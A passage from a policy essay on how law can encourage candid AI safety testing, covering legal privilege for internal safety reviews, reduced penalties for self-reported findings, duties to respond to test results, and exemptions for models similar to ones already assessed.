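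AI Frontiers raises similar doubts about state laws that rely on auditors, noting that qualified independent auditors are scarce and warning that too much emphasis on procedure could produce "accountability theatre". Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee auditors, which could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Repeating an audit would catch careless work, but it would show that a test was useless only if the second auditor had to ask what the test was for.

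### Keeping candid results out of court

A developer is more likely to look for serious problems if what it finds can't be used against it. American courts already give some protection of this kind. A claimant generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent before it, because allowing this would discourage repairs. But claimants can usually still obtain the results of tests run before the accident through discovery.

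Legislators could go further and give internal safety reviews a privilege, a right to keep them out of court. Hospitals have had one since Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. It protects analyses of medical errors that hospitals prepare for approved safety organisations, but patients who sue can still obtain ordinary medical records. A similar privilege for AI developers might protect a team's analysis of why a model failed but still let injured people obtain the model's answers and release history.

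The effect of a privilege depends heavily on whether the developer can give it up when a result is flattering. In the earlier lawsuit example, a test cost 1, and a clean result reduced expected legal costs from 6 to 3. With no privilege, a test that changed nothing saved the developer money only if the chance of a bad result, *b*, was below one in eight. If the developer can show clean results to the jury and hide bad ones, its net gain is

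$$3(1-b) - 1 = 2 - 3b$$

Under a one-sided privilege, the test is worth running for a developer whenever the chance of a bad result is below two in three. The privilege would therefore encourage the developer to run many tests for the record and show the jury only the ones its model passed.

Now suppose neither side can use the results. A test that changes nothing simply loses the developer 1. A test can still pay if it reveals a fault that the developer can fix. If the repair costs 1 and removes the risk of a suit, each bad result saves 5, for a net gain of

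$$5b - 1$$

This is positive only if the chance of a bad result is above one in five. The developer would then prefer tests likely to reveal a problem it can fix, which are the tests a safety team should want.

Under a two-sided rule, a developer that tested well could not prove it, and a person injured by a fault could not prove that the company had found and ignored it. One compromise would be to end the privilege if, within a fixed time, the developer neither fixed a serious problem nor explained to a regulator why it hadn't. A new privilege would also have to guarantee that engineers could read the findings, which they cannot do in many data breach investigations.

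Lighter penalties are another way to encourage candour. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has waived or reduced some penalties for companies that find a violation through their own audits, report it promptly and correct it. This approach suits AI regulators because it lets them reward developers for acting on evaluation results as well as for producing them.

The federal government may be moving in this direction. In October, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force created by President Trump, warned that it would not tolerate late reports of incidents. It has since urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website. Such limits would not protect developers from lawsuits by injured people, so developers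 would still have some reason to fear a bad result.

Texas has a more direct defence in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. A company is protected from liability under the act if it discovers its own violation through testing, including red-teaming. The incentive to test is limited because most of the act's bans on private companies cover AI built or used with the intention of causing certain harms, and a company rarely needs a test to learn what it intended. The defence also doesn't cover ordinary negligence suits, so it probably has little effect on the tests that developers avoid.

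Legislators can also protect outside testers, who have less reason than the developer to avoid a bad result. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours for researchers who test models in good faith, disclose problems responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. These would protect researchers from lawsuits and from losing their accounts with the developer. Developers could promise much of this in their terms of service without waiting for a new law.

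Auditors may need protection as well, because their fees are small compared with what a lawsuit could cost them. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors will refuse to audit the riskiest systems, where an independent opinion would be most useful. They also warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for a harm that the audit covered.

### Duties to respond to findings

A developer can produce a candid result, keep it out of court and still do nothing about it. The Belfer Center study suggests that outsiders usually can't tell when this happens. The law could require the developer to respond to the result by stating, within a fixed time, what it changed or why it changed nothing.

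Such a duty would make useless tests easier to spot. If a developer gave the same explanation for doing nothing after every possible result, a regulator could ask why it was still running the test. SB 3444 would not have achieved this, because it called only for examples of actions the developer might take. The model bill comes closer by calling for records of decisions to release a model despite known risks.

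A duty to answer findings could lead developers to avoid tests that might produce them. Legislators could reduce this risk by applying the duty to outsiders' findings as well, or by requiring some tests that are likely to reveal problems. They would also need to set how serious a finding must be to require an answer. Otherwise, staff could spend more time answering trivial reports than fixing important problems. If publishing an answer would help attackers, the developer could send it to a regulator in confidence.

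The Super Intelligence Force already demands that companies disclose incidents immediately and act decisively to repair any harm. Eastland reports that the Force did not specify the consequences for companies that fail to do so, and that legal experts doubt whether existing law is strong enough for the government to enforce accountability for AI agents. The demand also applies only after an incident, so it doesn't cover worrying test results that haven't led to one.

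### Lighter duties for similar models

The European Code of Practice already exempts developers from bringing in outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model, normally one that has been through the full assessment. Broadly, the new model must not create new routes to serious harm or score higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other difference likely to raise the risk.

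Anthropic used much the same reasoning when it skipped the expensive tests for Sonnet 5. A clear legal exemption could help more cautious companies skip such tests without worrying that a jury would later hold it against them. The European exemption concerns regulators, though, so an American developer would need a similar rule for lawsuits.

SB 3444 contained a much looser exemption. It waived both the protocol and the report if the developer did not "reasonably foresee any material difference" in abilities or critical risks from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way. The bill did not require a benchmark comparison to support that judgement. A developer could therefore have kept its liability shield by expecting no change and not checking, so the exemption would have done more to reward ignorance than to reduce wasteful testing.

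Even an honest comparison can mislead if each model only has to resemble the one before it. If a developer released ten successive models, each 5% more capable than the last, the tenth would be 63% more capable than the model the developer first assessed. The law should therefore require developers to compare each new model with the last fully assessed one, as the European approach normally does.

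Quick benchmarks also miss changes outside the model, such as a new tool that lets it act on other people's computers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings list the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. A developer could treat exemptions from testing the same way. If it skipped an uplift trial because the new model had no access to laboratory equipment, the exemption would end when it gave the model that access.
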